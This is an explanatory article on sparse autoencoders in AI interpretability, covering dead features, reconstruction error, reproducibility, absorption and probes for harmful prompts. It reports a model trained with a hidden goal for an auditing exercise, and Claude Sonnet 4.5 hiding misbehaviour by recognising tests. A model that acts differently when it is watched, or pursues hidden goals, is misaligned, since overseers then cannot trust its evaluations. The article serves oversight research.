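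The 25 directions don't correspond to 25 separate ideas, however. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them showed up at any one time across the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 showed up after it had read only the first few. The researchers think the model was representing the category through the words that belong to it. Neuroscientists face a similar choice about what to count when the activity of many neurons can be described with fewer dimensions.

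Anthropic's researchers still used sparse autoencoders to check the results. Only a small fraction of the autoencoder's features aligned with the word directions, and most of the others related to grammar and other low-level processing. In some layers, though, the best-aligned features had stronger effects on the next stage of processing than the word directions did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the features sometimes represent a concept more accurately, because they don't have to match a single token.

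### Comparisons with neuroscience

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face compares sparse autoencoders to the microscopes biologists use to study cells. The comparison fits the tool's purpose. But unlike a biologist choosing a microscope, a researcher training an autoencoder sets a limit in advance on how many features it can show.

Mineault and colleagues compare the methods of neuroscience and AI interpretability. They note that neuroscience has already inspired some interpretability methods. They propose using more methods from neuroscience to study AI models, and they suggest that neuroscientists adopt methods from interpretability.

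Gurnee and colleagues make a more detailed comparison, using global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at the same time, mostly outside awareness. A few of their results enter a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use them, and a person can report and reason with these results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain controls her posture and breathing without her noticing, but who can describe an image that comes to mind. The researchers argue that the word directions play a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

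The researchers also tested for something like "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none jump that the theory predicts when information enters the workspace. They blended the model's input for two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, in sentences about wanting to visit a place. The activations changed gradually with the blend in the early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the model they switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, though the researchers say it is unclear whether competition for a place in the model's workspace works as it does in the brain.

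Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work as neuroscientists in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge some large differences between Claude and a brain. They did not find clearly separate specialised processes, and the brain broadcasts information through loops of connections that a language model lacks. While the model processes one token, information passes through its layers in only one direction.

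## How far feature counts can be trusted

Anthropic chose the size of its largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, 34 million features, in advance, so that number doesn't measure how much anyone understood about the model. Most of the features never became active when Anthropic tested the dictionary.

### Dead features

Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A month later, in June 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the same test to their dictionary for GPT-4.

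| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 14.9 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had eight times as many features as its middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. The GPT-4 dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more live features.

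A feature that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't correct it and it stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die this way. To prevent this, they started each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its direction and added a term to the loss that trains dead features to account for the remaining error. Dead features were a serious but largely solvable problem in early 2024.

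The test also counts some working features as dead. A feature that responds to something appearing once in a hundred million tokens has about a 90% chance of staying inactive throughout a ten-million-token sample.

### Activity that the features miss

Live features don't account for everything in a layer. Those in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. To test how much it matters what a dictionary misses, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and ran the rest of the model on that. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

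An older measure gives the same dictionary a score of 98.2%. It compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero:

score = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_model)

Each L is the model's loss, so lower is better. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when the layer is set to zero, and is 2.18 when the reconstruction replaces the layer's output. The score is then (12.0 − 2.18)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 98.2%. Setting a layer to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

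Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but only slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results. With 32 features active at each token, it simplifies to roughly

error = 0.20 + 1.5 × n^(−0.163)

where n is the number of features and the error is a share of the variation in the activations. By this formula, 16 million features leave an error of about 30%, and doubling the number of features reduces it to 29%. No number of features would bring it below 20%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise, or some structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. In December 2025 Nanda (2025), who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the error still showed no signs of going away.

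### Two runs, two dictionaries

If a model had one true set of features and autoencoders found it, training twice should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on a small language model, Pythia 160M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same text in the same order, changing only the random initial weights.

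They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if the two features' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their directions did too, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Only 42% of features met this standard. For dictionaries with 131,072 features on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

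Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the features in each dictionary, or about 11,500, had no match in any of the other eight. Across all nine, more than 100,000 features appeared in only one dictionary, three times as many as a single dictionary holds.

Many of these unmatched features were understandable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which texts would activate it. A single run therefore misses features that another would find. A researcher who finds no feature for deception in a dictionary can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

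An experimenter can sometimes check a spike sorter's units with a second electrode, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against.

The training method affects how well the runs agree. Autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty were more consistent than those that keep only the k strongest features, although the latter reconstruct activations better. Earlier studies that used the penalty on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% of features in both runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Comparisons between Gemma Scope dictionaries are somewhat doubtful because Google DeepMind started all of them from the same random numbers, which may make them look more alike than independent runs would. Researchers were still studying the problem in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of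 Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* appeared.

### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". This raises the count but does little harm, because both features are easy to recognise.

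Absorption is harder to detect. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, one feature seemed to respond to tokens that start with S. It was active for most such tokens but not for "short", which had its own feature. That feature had absorbed the information about the word's first letter. When the researchers switched it off, the model became much worse at naming that letter. After they removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed toward "starts with S", switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

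The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two directions at right angles, each with a length of 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction needs an activation of 1 on both, a total of 2, to reconstruct the activity for "short". A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower total activation, which leaves the "starts with S" feature off.

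Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested on real language models, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was worse in dictionaries with more features and in those with fewer active at a time. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to detect deception, because people usually judge a feature by the texts that activate it, and those don't include the deceptive texts it misses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together in the training data, an autoencoder that only learns to rebuild activations can't reliably separate them.

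### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a smaller one. They moved features from a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 Small into a 768-feature dictionary for the same model. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, it had supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked.

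At this size, doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features revealed a lot that was new. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these to the smaller dictionary tended to improve it. The other 879 mostly covered what the smaller dictionary already represented.

But a dictionary can also grow by combining features it already has. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" then takes one active feature instead of two. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the same change would turn 200 features into 10,000 without describing anything new.

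The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This autoencoder had 2,304 building blocks and used about four of them to represent each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts such as science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

The building blocks accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so combinations of them don't fully describe the original features. Leask and colleagues also studied only two fairly small models, with dictionaries much smaller than Anthropic's largest. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. If they are right, a model has no single correct number of features.

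A later design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains a small dictionary inside a larger one and requires the small one to rebuild the activations by itself. A general feature in the small dictionary can't so easily leave gaps for specific features to fill, because most of those specific features are outside it. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) thought this design had made substantial progress against both absorption and unwanted combinations.

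Smith and colleagues also use a hypothetical dictionary of 131,072 features to show how the share of understandable features can mislead. In it, 4,000 incomprehensible features do nearly all the reconstruction, and each of the others responds to one particular pair of words. About 97% of the features would be easy to explain but would account for very little of what the model does. The researchers therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. They also changed the sparsity penalty to discourage features that are active on more than about a tenth of tokens, which removed most of these features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

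### Detecting harmful requests

An imperfect dictionary may still be useful. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published tests of whether features could help detect harmful user requests to a model. They compared features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations that researchers train on labelled examples. A probe takes little compute to train, unlike a dictionary, but it finds only what the researchers have labelled.

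The detectors were trained on about 4,000 prompts to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then tested on 3,850 prompts from other collections. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into helping, and some harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe did better than the features on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. No single feature could properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 could, but it still did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training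 of the dictionary on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was activity that the dictionary missed. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, which means it would put about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order instead of about one in 1,000.

Harmful intent may be a poor match for a dictionary, because it depends on a judgement that the model may not represent as one concept. But other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that features sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Anthropic's researchers did find a slight advantage for features in detecting misuse of biology, when they used each feature's highest activation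 in the prompt.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that testing every concept in the same layer puts features at a disadvantage. The model may represent a concept with a few features in one layer and many in another, and this affects a linear probe less. The commenter also thought the results matter little for people who use features only for discovery.

Smith and colleagues had themselves used features to find a flaw in their data. While building their test, they noticed that one of the best features for spotting harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts in their data were instructions, so every question was harmless. They corrected this before training the probe that outperformed the features, so the features had probably contributed to the probe's better result. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler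 methods can find such flaws too.

### Hidden goals and recognised tests

Features look more useful when researchers don't know what they are searching for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. Nanda counts the discovery of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But because the successful teams also had the training data, their results don't show how much the features contributed. The organisers also knew the model had a hidden goal, whereas nobody knows whether an ordinary model has one.

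Anthropic used a related method when it checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. In the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

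The best direction for this came from comparing the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. It is also hard to be sure that the extra misbehaviour was there all along, because changing a model's activations can have side effects.

Finding a relevant feature also doesn't explain how the model reached an answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing tries to explain this by mapping which features influenced which others as the model processed a prompt. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's researchers wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen those prompts themselves, and even the successful maps covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Absorption makes the task harder, because a researcher may need many features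 to describe even a simple mechanism.

### Useful tools or complete explanations

After the tests on harmful requests, the Google DeepMind team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, though Google still released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. That December, Nanda argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by how well they perform on practical tasks. His team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error, and he thinks it learned little from this because nobody knew how that error related to a dictionary's usefulness. He recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as linear probes or asking the model, and developing new ones only if those fail.

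He also thinks complete explanations are a long way off. Models now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so researchers would have to explain much more than a single pass through the network.

Leo Gao, lead author on the GPT-4 dictionary study, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He points to progress in finding simpler circuits that more rigorously match how a model actually works, and argues that understanding a mechanism makes failures much easier to diagnose. One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable, because AI models inherit much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. The flaws in dictionaries support Nanda's view of current tools, but they don't show that other routes to a complete explanation will fail.

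Critics of the practical approach doubt that researchers can recognise valuable work in advance. A commenter on Nanda's essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers have a score to improve, they stop trying to understand the model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the move to practical tasks but asks how anyone would notice that a task had stopped measuring progress toward safer AI. Nanda acknowledges this danger. A lie detector that catches only a model's open admissions could score perfectly on a test and still miss a strategic lie.

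*Automated Interpretability Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes judging an explanation by whether experts can use it to find a model's errors and software can then fix them. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests that researchers might question and edit models in ordinary language, partly because not every feature in a dictionary is understandable or useful.

How complete a dictionary needs to be also depends on what researchers want to establish. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summed up the practical hope as detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other methods to fill the gaps. That detection rate would catch about 81% of the concepts, which might well be enough to discover a hidden goal but would not be enough to show that a model has none, since a goal could be among the 19% missed.
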